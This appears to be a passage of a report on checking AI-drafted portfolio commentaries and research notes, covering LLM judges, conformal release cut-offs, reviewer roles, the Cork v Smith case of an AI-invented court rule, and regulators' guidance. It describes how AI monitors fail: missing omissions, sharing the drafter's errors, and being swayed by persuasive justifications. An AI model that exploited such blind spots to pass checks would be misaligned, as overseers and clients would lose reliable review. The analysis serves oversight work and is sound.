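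The software then looks for a source for each statement. The price record confirms the 8% fall, but nothing in the firm's records explains it, so "weak demand in China" fails. If the software could also search the news, the claim might pass because an article mentioned the company and Chinese demand together. A pass shows only that a source appears to support the statement. If a language model does this check, it needs the source as well as the statement. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer once the researchers also gave it three source passages.

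An LLM judge then assesses balance, such as whether the commentary gives a paragraph to the best holding and half a line to the worst. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on testing AI in finance, recommends scoring qualities such as correctness and completeness separately, because a system can do well on tone while getting facts wrong. It also recommends calibrating the judge against cases that people have rated. A good score then suggests that those people would probably have approved the text, but a regulator might still object to it.

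Finally, the software combines the results into a risk score and either releases the draft or sends it to a person. A wrong return figure should send a draft to a person even if it does well on every other check. This draft would reach the reviewer with several flags, but none would cover the suspended fund unless someone had written a rule requiring commentaries to report suspensions. Under FINRA's current rule, a draft that requires a principal's approval still requires it after passing every check.

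### LLM judges and financial rules

A general-purpose safety filter is a poor substitute for a compliance check, because specific regulations define most financial violations. *FinGuard* (2026) introduced a set of test cases for compliance checks, with expert labels covering 11 categories and 35 subcategories of violation. The cases include users' requests and models' responses, such as practical guidance on illegal fundraising. A firm could use them to screen automated judges, but would still need examples from its own documents.

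Judges can also rely on the wrong clues. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language models as monitors for five kinds of market manipulation. When they removed names that revealed the traders' roles, the monitors' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. A conventional detector trained on labelled examples did better with the same evidence.

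The researchers also found that Claude Fable accepted more rule-breaking orders when it could read the traders' reasons for them. It made this error less often when told to check the rules explicitly. A fluent explanation in a draft might sway a judge of portfolio commentary in the same way. The test used trading orders, so the size of the effect may differ for documents.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

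In a study published in August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested how well LLM judges detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single planted error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in 202 it was an added or altered one. They compared eight versions of a judge that read each note alongside the transcript of the consultation. The versions differed in whether they checked for completeness, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they answered once or eight times.

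The eight versions of the judge ranked the faulty note below the clean one in 79–94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50–63% of pairs with omissions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Doctors in the patient-message experiment missed both kinds of error at similar rates, so the greater difficulty with omissions may be specific to machines.

In practice, a firm has no clean version of a draft to compare it with. When the judges saw each note on its own, the best scoring version flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged over 40% of notes with omissions, but also 32% of clean ones.

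The obvious remedies mostly changed how often the judge flagged notes, without making it much better at telling good notes from bad. Asking about completeness, using scores and combining eight answers all had small effects. The researchers also had software rewrite the instructions, but the improvements disappeared on new consultations. In one commercial judge, deleting a line that said omissions were not errors didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

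The fact-by-fact method mentioned earlier worked better, and the researchers tested two versions of it. The first listed and checked the facts in separate steps, and flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. The second did everything in one call to the model, which was given more computing time to reason.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged | What the reviewer receives | Cost per note |
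|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity | $0.45 |
| One longer call | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score | $0.046 |

If these rates held for the wealth manager and 100 of its 10,000 drafts had omissions, the longer call would flag 37 of them, along with about 614 good drafts. The other 63 drafts with omissions could go out unread. At the same cost per document, the firm would pay about $460 a quarter for the longer call or $4,500 for the separate steps.

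A firm's risk score should also let one serious failure outweigh many passes. A typical note contained dozens of facts, so averaging the results for all of them hid the missing one. In a smaller test, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of notes with omissions, while an average score caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

Both methods nearly always failed when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else. They also raised far more false alarms on real notes from commercial products, flagging 22.4% and 44.2% of notes that an earlier audit had cleared. After the researchers reset its threshold, the longer call caught 32.2% of real notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the cleared ones. A firm would therefore have to set thresholds using its own drafts.

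The main results come from one family of models, and a judge from another family did better with ordinary instructions. The researchers also build commercial evaluation tools, but they released their test cases and prompts.

For portfolio commentaries, the judge could start from the FCA's list of required content. Software could add items from each client's records, such as large losses, major sales and suspended funds, and the judge could look for each one in the draft. This approach is promising, but no one has yet published a test of it on portfolio commentaries.

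### Shared errors between drafter and judge

A language model used as a judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges marked wrong answers as correct when those answers matched their own. They overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a research review, warns that a GPT-based judge may rate GPT-written clinical text highly even when it contains errors that neither model can detect.

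Using a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

The researchers apply the earlier adjustment for correlated errors to groups of judges. The average correlation between the three leading models' errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and their agreement adds little to one model's verdict. Ten judges built from smaller models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

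Making a panel of judges more varied can also make it less accurate. Combining six leading judges with five weaker ones provided the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges, but their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Another option is to use a cheap AI judge first and send its uncertain cases to a stronger one. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) guaranteed over 80% agreement with people this way while judging almost 80% of a set of chatbot comparisons. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that combining language models with another type of AI judge brought only small gains, because both tended to make the same errors.

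The wealth manager gets its most independent evidence from checks that don't use a language model. Software that compares a fee with the client's account may have bugs, but it won't misread the sentence the way the drafting model might. For judgments about balance, the firm can collect real mistakes made by its drafting model and test whether the judge catches them.

### Setting the cut-off for release

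Once each draft has a score, the firm must decide which scores are good enough for release. It can't rely on a model's stated confidence. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), six models reported average confidence of 74–97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the task.

Selective release sets the cut-off using past drafts whose errors are already known. The wealth manager could do it as follows:

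1. Choose a limit on the error rate among released drafts, such as 1%, and a list of possible cut-offs.
2. Have people check a random set of drafts for errors, and have the software score the same drafts.
3. Start with the strictest cut-off, count the faulty drafts that it would release, and calculate the 95% upper bound on their error rate.
4. If the bound is below 1%, try the next cut-off. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.
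5. Release new drafts that score at or above that cut-off, and send the rest to people.

Here is an invented example with 2,000 labelled drafts:

| Minimum confidence score | Drafts released | Faulty drafts among them | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 0 | 0.99% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 500 | 1 | 0.95% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 800 | 3 | 0.97% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05% | Fail |

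The firm would use a cut-off of 0.85 and release 40% of its drafts unread. At 0.80 the observed error rate is only 0.5%, but there are too few drafts to rule out a true rate above 1%, so that cut-off fails. The firm stops at the first failure because, if it tried every cut-off and picked the loosest one that passed, an unsafe cut-off would have more chances to pass by luck.

#### What the guarantee means

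The procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a cut-off with a true error rate above 1%. This holds however the drafting model works, as long as the labels are right and future drafts come from the same mix as the labelled ones. The guarantee covers released drafts as a group, so the chance of error for a particular client could be much higher.

The number of clean drafts the firm needs depends on the formula. To support a 1% limit with 95% confidence, the Hoeffding bound, a general-purpose formula that Kotte tested, would require about 18,400. The calculation used here requires 299, but it applies only when each draft is counted as either faulty or not faulty.

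Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use labelled cases to give guarantees of this kind. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, used one to select trustworthy AI-written radiology reports. They trained a program to predict how good each report was, then compared each new report with a separate set of labelled ones:

*p* = (1 + number of bad labelled reports that score at least as high) ÷ (number of labelled reports + 1)

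A small *p* means few bad reports scored as well as the new one. A standard statistical procedure then uses all the *p* values to decide which reports to release. It keeps the expected share of bad reports among those released below the chosen limit. The limit applies to the average over many uses, so an individual batch can exceed it.

These methods can't make a poor drafting model good. If *μ* is the share of faulty drafts and *α* is the limit, Kotte shows that the firm must withhold at least (*μ* − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*) of its drafts. With 2% faulty and a 1% limit, that is about 101 of 10,000. The firm could withhold so few only with a perfect score, because all 101 would have to be faulty.

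#### When future drafts are different

The guarantee can fail if the new drafts differ from the labelled ones. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and used them on another where the average error rate was above the limit. The released outputs exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 such tests. For the wealth manager, a market fall or a new drafting model could have a similar effect.

An overall error limit can also hide a high error rate on difficult cases. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a test on maths problems with a 40% limit on errors. The method released 88% of answers at the easiest level and 6% at the hardest, but 49% of those released at the hardest level were wrong. Clients who invest with borrowed money would therefore need a cut-off based on their own commentaries.

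The labels are another weak point, especially if a language model supplies them. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used conformal methods to flag unsupported sentences in medical summaries. They aimed to miss an unsupported sentence in no more than 15% of documents. When they added labelling mistakes that matched the judge's own, the rate reached 27% in one set of hospital records. Labels from people who check the records take longer to produce but avoid this problem.

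The CARE system flags individual sentences. It flagged 8–24% of sentences, whereas a system that withheld whole summaries under the same limit would have rejected 28–84% of summaries. Flagging sentences suits a workflow in which a person reads every draft, but under exception routing, a draft with even one flagged sentence still has to go to a person.

### What routing does to the 200 faulty drafts

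Suppose 200 of the wealth manager's 10,000 drafts are faulty. Routing sends 2,000 drafts to people, including 140 (70%) of the faulty ones. If reviewers catch 30% of those, they remove 42. The other 98 go out after review and 60 more go out unread, so clients receive 158 faulty commentaries. A random sample of 2,000 would include only 40 faulty drafts. Reviewers would remove 12 of them, and clients would receive 188 faulty commentaries.

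| Drafts that people read | Detection rate | Faulty drafts they see | Faulty drafts they catch | Faulty commentaries released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 30% | 40 | 12 | 188 |
| Routed 2,000 | 30% | 140 | 42 | 158 |
| Routed 2,000 | 50% | 140 | 70 | 130 |
| All 10,000 | 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |

The earlier formula for the released-error rate still works if *f* is redefined as the share of faulty drafts that people see, here 70%, instead of the share of all drafts they see.

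Most of the errors released in the first routed example were in drafts that a reviewer had read. The unread drafts have an error rate of 0.75%, which would meet a 1% limit, but 4.9% of the reviewed drafts still contain errors when they are released. Selective release limits errors only among the unread drafts, so the firm also needs good reviewers.

Routing may help reviewers catch a larger share of errors. About 7% of the drafts they read would be faulty instead of 2%, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. The two reviewers in the earlier example would also have about 27 minutes per commentary instead of five and a half. If their detection rate rose above 43%, routing would release fewer errors than a hurried review of every draft.

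Flags show reviewers where to look, but the evidence that they help is mixed. In a small trial of the CARE system, three clinicians completed 75 reviews. Without flags, they detected 50.4% of omissions, the rate given earlier. With flags, the clinicians and the system together found 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own detection rate rose to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. They edited flagged and unflagged unsupported sentences at about the same rate.

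Reviewers may also stop looking once they have dealt with the flags. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-checking tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. The veterinary radiologists tried the same approach. The paper demonstrates the tool on only one academic manuscript.

The assumption that 20% of drafts contain 70% of the errors also needs testing. In *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues ranked 720 answers, half of them wrong, about financial tables and scientific claims, and allowed people to review only 20%. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by risk left 60.5%. The lowest possible figure was 60%, because people could review at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. These rates therefore don't show how well routing would work when only 2% of drafts are faulty.

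The researchers' preferred ranking also considered how serious each error was and how easily someone could correct it. It sent 93% of the wrong numbers to review, but only 22% of unsupported additions and none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. Those answers ranked low because the source often didn't show how to correct them. At the wealth manager, ordinary software can already catch most wrong numbers, so reviewers would be more useful for checking claims such as one that credits the whole portfolio with a single fund's success. The firm should make sure its risk score doesn't push drafts with such claims to the back of the queue.

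## Who reviews, who authorises a step and who answers for errors

Someone has to decide what the risk score measures, where to set the cut-off for release, and when people can stop reading every draft. As a firm relaxes review, its clients depend more on these decisions and less on the people who correct the commentaries. The firm therefore needs to know who makes each decision and who can stop a release.

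### Roles for one research note and one client report

Suppose a language model drafts two documents, a note on a retailer's shares that a US broker-dealer will publish to retail customers and one of the wealth manager's quarterly commentaries. US rules in effect require two people to read the note, the analyst who certifies its views and the supervisory analyst or other registered principal who approves it. No UK rule specifies who approves the commentary, so the wealth manager might assign that to the client's adviser.

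Beyond those requirements, firms can largely divide the work as they choose. One reasonable division is:

| Role | What it checks | What it can stop | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst (research note) | Whether the views are their own and the facts match the company's filings | The note, by refusing to certify it | Edits, sources and the certification |
| Adviser (client report) | Whether the figures and explanations fit this client's account | That client's report | Edits, and the time of approval or rejection |
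| Supervisory analyst or principal (research note) | Balance, disclosures and the basis for recommendations | Publication of the note | Name and approval date |
| Compliance | Whether the firm's procedures meet the rules and staff follow them | A type of document or claim, such as forecasts | Procedures, test results and breaches |
| Validation team | Error rates, detection rates and the automated checks | A new model version or a move to the next stage | Test data, results and known weaknesses |
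| Internal audit | Whether the other teams did their jobs properly | Usually nothing directly, but it can report to the board | Findings and deadlines for fixing them |
| Software supplier | Its own product, before launch and after updates | A feature or version | Test reports and notices of changes, if the contract requires them |

The adviser and the validation team notice different things. An adviser may know that a client is about to retire and that the commentary's optimistic paragraph on risky shares will alarm them. But an adviser with 30 clients sees too few drafts to judge the system's error rate. If 2% of drafts are faulty, there is a 55% chance that all 30 will be sound. The validation team can measure the rate across thousands of drafts, but knows little about any one client.

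Internal audit should not help design the tests, because it would later have to audit its own work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, gives audit a similar role, in which it generally evaluates whether other teams' work is rigorous rather than repeating that work.

Suppliers know the most about the software, but they may keep the code and data confidential and they want to keep the customer. Their test results are useful background for the firm's own tests.

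### How the work changes at each stage

| Stage | Analyst or adviser | Compliance and principals | Validation team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs | Marks errors in drafts | Define a material error | Designs the test |
| Pre-use review | Edits and approves every item | Approve research, and check that reviewers follow procedures | Measures how many errors reviewers catch |
| Post-use review | Reads every item after release and corrects errors | Decide which errors clients must hear about | Compares error rates with those from the previous stage |
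| Sampling review | Reads the selected items | Choose which groups need extra checks | Designs the random sample and calculates the error rate |
| Exception routing | Investigates the drafts that fail | Decide which failures always need a person | Tests the automated checks and sets the cut-off |

For research that needs a principal's approval, the later stages apply only to checks beyond that approval.

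Investigating an exception means correcting the draft and checking whether the same error affects others. In the earlier example of 50 clients whose shared fund had the wrong benchmark, a reviewer who corrects only one commentary leaves the other 49 wrong.

The later stages also save less time than they seem to. At 20 minutes per commentary, careful review of all 10,000 takes about 3,300 hours. Exception routing that sends 2,000 to people takes about 670 hours, but labelling 2,000 past drafts to set the cut-off takes another 670. The firm has to repeat much of the labelling when it changes the drafting model. In a quarter with a new model, the total is about 40% of full review, before anyone investigates the causes of errors. Some of that work needs statistical skills that a good adviser may not have.

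### When drafting outpaces checking

Research notes arrive throughout the day and lose value quickly, so even a small increase in drafts can cause long delays. Suppose a supervisory analyst can review ten notes a day. If notes arrive at random and take varying times to review, a standard queueing formula gives the average time from arrival to approval:

1 ÷ (notes the analyst can review per day − notes arriving per day)

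With eight notes a day, the average is half a working day. If AI drafting raises the number to 9.5, the average rises to two days. At ten or more a day, the backlog keeps growing.

The firm can then hire more reviewers, publish late, produce fewer notes or read faster. Faster reading is the hardest to detect, because a two-minute approval and a twenty-minute approval leave the same name and date in the records. To detect it, the firm has to record how long reviewers spend on each item.

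No investment firm appears to have published its review times or backlogs from before and after it adopted AI drafting. The UBS figures given earlier allow a rough estimate of output per analyst. If UBS had 720 analysts throughout and both sources counted documents in the same way, output rose from about 69 documents per analyst a year to about 83. That is still only one every three working days, though many will cluster around company results. The figures don't show whether AI caused the increase or whether anyone read the documents less carefully.

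Garfield.Law's volume also looks manageable so far. Slaughter and May (2026) report that clients started more than 600 claims on its platform in just over a year, or roughly 11 a week. For one claim that went to trial, the system drafted the letter before claim, the claim itself, a response to the defence and four witness statements. Even so, a small team of solicitors could probably read everything at that rate, so cost would be a stronger reason than capacity to move to sampling now.

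### Cork v Smith

Review can fail even when there is only one letter to check. In March 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons was handling a routine, unopposed High Court application in London to replace an insolvency practitioner who was changing firms. The judge asked what power the court had to release the practitioner from liability for his work as a liquidator. Judge Mullen (2026), in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, later set out what happened, using the lawyers' messages and 59 pages of AI transcripts.

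A junior solicitor put the question to an AI tool the firm was piloting. The tool invented the text of a court rule that gave exactly this power. Its answer included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The solicitor apparently didn't check, and used the AI to draft a letter quoting the invented rule.

Two supervisors received the draft on 30 March. The partner assumed the quotation was accurate and replied at 1.10 pm that the documents looked "good to go". The senior associate approved the letter at 2.10 pm after a cursory review, because the partner had already checked it. The junior then asked the AI about the wording again, and it couldn't verify the text. The junior removed the quotation marks, apparently without telling either supervisor, and sent the letter at 2.51 pm.

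After the judge pointed out that the rule didn't exist, the firm sent a second letter claiming that the quotation summarised several real provisions. The junior had used AI to draft this letter too. The senior associate assumed the junior had done some real research, so approved the letter without referring it to the partner.

Pinsent Masons' AI policy already required users to check facts and a suitably qualified person to check client work. The judge, Mullen, found that the supervisors had apparently failed to supervise the junior adequately, though they hadn't intended to mislead the court and didn't know AI had been used. Either supervisor could have found the error by looking up the rule. In his judgment, he publicly admonished the firm and both supervisors, and the firm referred itself to the SRA. He made no final findings of fact, and the junior, whom he didn't name, gave no evidence.

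The case shows several ways two approvals can provide less protection than one careful check. The second reviewer relied on the first, and the junior changed the text after both had approved it. When the court questioned the letter, one of the people who had approved it also approved the explanation. A firm can prevent the last two problems by using software to lock the approved version and sending any reported error to someone who wasn't involved.

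It can also make sure that reviewers know when they are reading AI output. Goodman, in the Law Gazette, quotes the policy of another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, which requires anyone who passes on AI-generated work to say that they used AI, confirm that they checked the output and be able to provide the sources.

Mullen also noted that the court was especially exposed because no opposing party was there to point out the error. He caught it because the rule surprised him and he looked it up, which few clients would do with a portfolio commentary.

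### Who should authorise the next stage

Suppose the wealth manager's head of client reporting can decide alone whether to relax review. In the earlier example, moving from a hurried review of all 10,000 commentaries to a 10% sample saves about 825 hours a quarter but lets 54 more faulty commentaries through. The department's budget reflects the savings almost immediately, while clients bear much of the harm from the errors.

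Wanting the step to succeed can sway the decision of even an honest head of client reporting, who may choose a calm quarter for the test, treat a borderline error as immaterial, or see a failed test as a practice run.

In its model-risk guidance, the Federal Reserve warns of similar conflicts between model developers and validators. It recommends "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get changes made. A junior validator whom the head of client reporting can overrule would lack that influence.

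The head of client reporting should still have a say, since they know how delays harm clients and which mistakes cause complaints. A validator judged only on errors has little reason to approve a step. It would make sense for client reporting to propose each step, the validation team and compliance each to have a veto, and a senior manager outside client reporting to make the final decision. A small firm without separate teams could pay an outside specialist to test the evidence.

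For the move to a 10% sample, the written decision should contain:

- the clients and documents it covers, and the versions of the model, instructions and automated checks;
- how many items people will review, when they will do it and who selects the items;
- all test results, including failed attempts, with the detection rate and the upper bound on the error rate;
- the expected effect on clients, here 54 more faulty commentaries a quarter, and why the firm accepts it;
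- the reviewers' names, the hours they have and their authority to hold a release;
- who proposed, tested and approved the change, what each stands to gain, and any objections;
- the date or event, such as a new model version, that ends the approval.

If a firm leaves out the expected number of extra errors, nobody can tell whether the manager who approved the step understood what they were accepting. The firm may be tempted to omit the number because a regulator or a client's lawyer could quote it later.

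National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms with no formal way to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, and others that had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them.

### US bank guidance on model risk

The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued their joint guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace a 2011 version. It applies to banks, so an independent broker-dealer or investment adviser can use it only as a model. It also excludes generative AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for it under its own risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that generative AI tools are still subject to general expectations for bank risk management.

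If a bank ran the wealth manager's system, the guidance would not cover the drafting model or the LLM judge, because they are generative. It would also exclude the software that compares fees with the client's account, because that software follows fixed rules. But it would probably cover a conventional statistical program that calculated each draft's risk score, since such a program produces a quantitative estimate.

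The guidance isn't enforceable, even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators also plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

Under the guidance, a bank that uses a model beyond its original purpose should consider further analysis and review its existing controls. This is particularly relevant to staged autonomy, because a model that the bank tested as a drafting aid for advisers arguably has a new purpose once its text goes to clients without anyone reading it first.

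On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI under the US government's new term "Super Intelligence". It suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure. In its example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By the same reasoning, a drafting tool becomes riskier when a bank stops reading its output, even if the software doesn't change.

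The OCC's AI supervisory framework has four illustrative risk tiers, from tools under full human control to autonomous systems with a large effect on customers, but no fixed controls for each, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The framework creates no new requirements. However, US regulators are already asking banks how they monitor and approve the actions of AI agents, and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

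### The UK's regime for senior managers

UK regulation puts more weight on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally. To do so, it has to show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing, and a wrong figure in one commentary wouldn't be enough to show that.

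What counts as reasonable is less clear when AI writes the documents. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice released in October, creates no new rules. According to the National Law Review, its examples of good practice include senior managers who take reasonable steps to understand AI risks, seek expert help when needed and treat human oversight as more than box-ticking. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable.

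Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for more. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it wanted guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance that regulators expect from senior managers when AI causes harm. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the FCA's examples shed little light on what it expects. The manager who approves the wealth manager's 10% sample therefore can't look up what error rate or sample size would be acceptable. The written decision described above would be the best evidence, for both that manager and the FCA, of whether the manager took reasonable steps.

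A bill before Parliament would remove the more prescriptive requirements of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime from legislation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), and had reached committee stage in the House of Lords in July. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* describes the aim as making the regime more flexible while keeping strong standards of accountability.

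### Whether a named reviewer protects anyone

Naming a reviewer can make a process look safer than it is. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, she argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

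The wealth manager's two reviewers fit this description. They have about eight seconds to check each claim, and their names are on all 10,000 approvals. If a client complains about a wrong return, the records show who approved it but not who decided that two reviewers were enough. The firm can blame human error, retrain the reviewer and leave the process unchanged.

The opposing argument is that removing the name makes matters worse. A client with a complaint could then find that a committee approved the system, the firm blames the supplier, and the supplier blames the firm's data. To take a small example, the OCC used AI to help prepare its framework and discloses that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved it, so readers know that someone checked it but not whom to ask about a mistake. A named person also has a reason to refuse approval or insist on more time.

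*Cork v Smith* supports this second argument, because both supervisors had the authority to stop the letter and could have checked the rule within minutes. Mullen named them but not the junior, so the criticism didn't fall only on the person closest to the AI. But the case involved one short letter, and the same supervisors would have had far less control over thousands of documents with a fixed deadline.

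The two arguments are compatible if people answer for what they control. A reviewer can fairly answer for the checks they had time to make, while the senior manager who set the staffing and approved the stage answers for the errors those choices made likely. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), OCC examiners may consider whether the people overseeing higher-risk AI have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. At the wealth manager, a reviewer who finds a wrong benchmark two days before the quarterly deadline should be able to hold every affected commentary without permission from the person who has to meet that deadline.

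## Monitoring after release and restoring full review

Once people stop reading every commentary before release, the firm has to look for mistakes in commentaries that clients have already received. It also has to decide in advance which results would lead it to restore full review. Otherwise, managers who have just cut their review costs may explain away a bad month.

### What the firm can still learn

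After release, the wealth manager can learn about errors from random samples, targeted samples, client complaints, its own corrections and planted test cases. Staff should draw the random sample from the archive of sent commentaries, so that the sample includes late changes and nobody preparing a draft knows whether a colleague will read it.

Targeted samples alone can't give an overall error rate because they don't measure errors in the documents left out. Suppose reviewers check all 200 commentaries for clients who invest with borrowed money and find 12 faulty ones. If the other 9,800 commentaries are all sound, the overall error rate is 0.12%. If 188 of them are faulty, it is 2%, and if 388 are, it is 4%.

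The firm therefore also has to sample the other 9,800 at random. Suppose it checks 800 of them and finds 16 faulty, which suggests about 196 faulty commentaries in that group. Adding the 12 gives 208, or about 2.1% of the total. Simply dividing the 28 faulty commentaries by the 1,000 checked would give 2.8%, because clients with borrowed money make up 20% of the sample but only 2% of all clients. (These figures assume that reviewers catch every error.)

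Complaints are a poor measure because few clients check their figures, but each one is a good reason to look for the same fault in other commentaries.

Corrections can rise because drafts have got worse or because reviewers have got better at finding errors. Deliberately planting errors in some drafts helps the firm tell which has happened. If reviewers keep catching about 80% of the planted errors while their corrections double, the drafts have probably got worse.

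### Switching rules in factories

Manufacturers and their customers have long had rules for inspecting less when quality is good and more when it worsens. The best known are in ISO 2859-1, an international standard for checking batches of goods. An inspector takes a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the number of faulty items is within a limit. The limit depends on the "acceptance quality limit", roughly the highest long-run share of faulty items that the customer will tolerate.

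Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection makes a batch harder to pass, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. The rules for moving between them appear in two charts, SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and, for the US equivalent, SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*:

| Move | ISO 2859-1 | US equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail | 2 of 5 consecutive batches fail |
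| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches pass | 5 consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | A running "switching score" reaches 30 | 10 consecutive batches pass |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails | 1 batch fails |
| Tightened to stopping inspection | 5 batches fail during tightened inspection | 5 consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection |

Inspection is reduced only after many good batches, and a single bad batch is enough to end the reduction. The latest edition of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), describes the switch to tightened inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, while reduced inspection is at the discretion of the responsible authority. A staged autonomy programme should likewise require a manager's approval to relax review but not to restore it.

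The 2026 edition also adds a way to skip inspection of randomly chosen batches once the producer and product have qualified. This would be risky for portfolio commentaries, because a bad data feed could spoil a single week's batch, and that batch might be one of those skipped.

The previous edition of these rules, ISO (1999), listed data, records and administrative procedures among the things they could cover, so it is reasonable to apply them to documents. That edition was intended mainly for a series of batches long enough for the switching rules to work, so it suits 10,000 similar commentaries better than an occasional research note. The main difference from manufacturing is that a factory's customer can refuse a bad batch, whereas a firm that samples after release has already sent the batch to its clients. A failed sample can then only lead to corrections and a stricter check on the next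 batch.

### An illustrative schedule for client commentaries

If the wealth manager sends all 10,000 commentaries on the same day, the sample results will come too late to protect anyone that quarter. Suppose instead that it staggers them in weekly batches of about 770, and that reviewers spend 20 minutes on each commentary they check and catch 80% of the faulty ones. It could then use this schedule, whose numbers are an illustration and don't come from ISO's tables:

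| Level | What people read each week | The batch passes with | What changes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 40 at random, after release | 2 or fewer faulty | One failure: normal |
| Normal | 80 at random, after release | 3 or fewer faulty | Two failures within five weeks: tightened. Ten passes in a row and a senior manager's approval: reduced |
| Tightened | 160 at random, before release | 4 or fewer faulty | Five passes in a row: normal. Five failures in total: full review |
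| Full review | All 770, before release | Does not apply | Passing the original stage gate again |

Under tightened review, the firm would hold a failed batch until people had read the rest of it. At any level of review, one severe error, such as including another client's holdings in a commentary, would immediately restore full review.

Ten passes in a row aren't strong evidence of quality. A system that gets 4% of commentaries wrong has about a 66% chance of passing ten in a row, which is one reason to also require a manager's approval for the reduced level of review.

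Restoring full review also requires enough reviewers. A firm that had cut its team from seven reviewers to two could review about 220 of the 770 weekly commentaries, and the other 550 would have to wait. Before it relaxes review, the firm should arrange a reserve of trained staff or a simpler fallback, such as a short commentary that an analyst writes once for each model portfolio.

### How long a rise in errors could go unseen

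Suppose the system is at the normal level and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Reviewers would find an average of 2.6 faulty commentaries a week instead of 1.3, and the chance of a failed week would rise from 4% to 25%. If *p* is the chance that a week fails, the average number of weeks before two failures occur within five weeks is:

1/*p* + 1/(*p* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup>))

The first term is the average wait for one failed week. The second is the further wait until another failure comes soon enough after an earlier one. With *p* at 25%, the total is about ten weeks. During that time about 300 faulty commentaries would reach clients, twice as many as before the rise. There is a 22% chance that the firm would still be at the normal level after a full quarter.

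The result depends heavily on how well reviewers catch errors:

| Detection rate | Faulty commentaries allowed in a sample of 80 | Average time to notice a rise to 4% | Average time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 10 weeks | 3.7 years |
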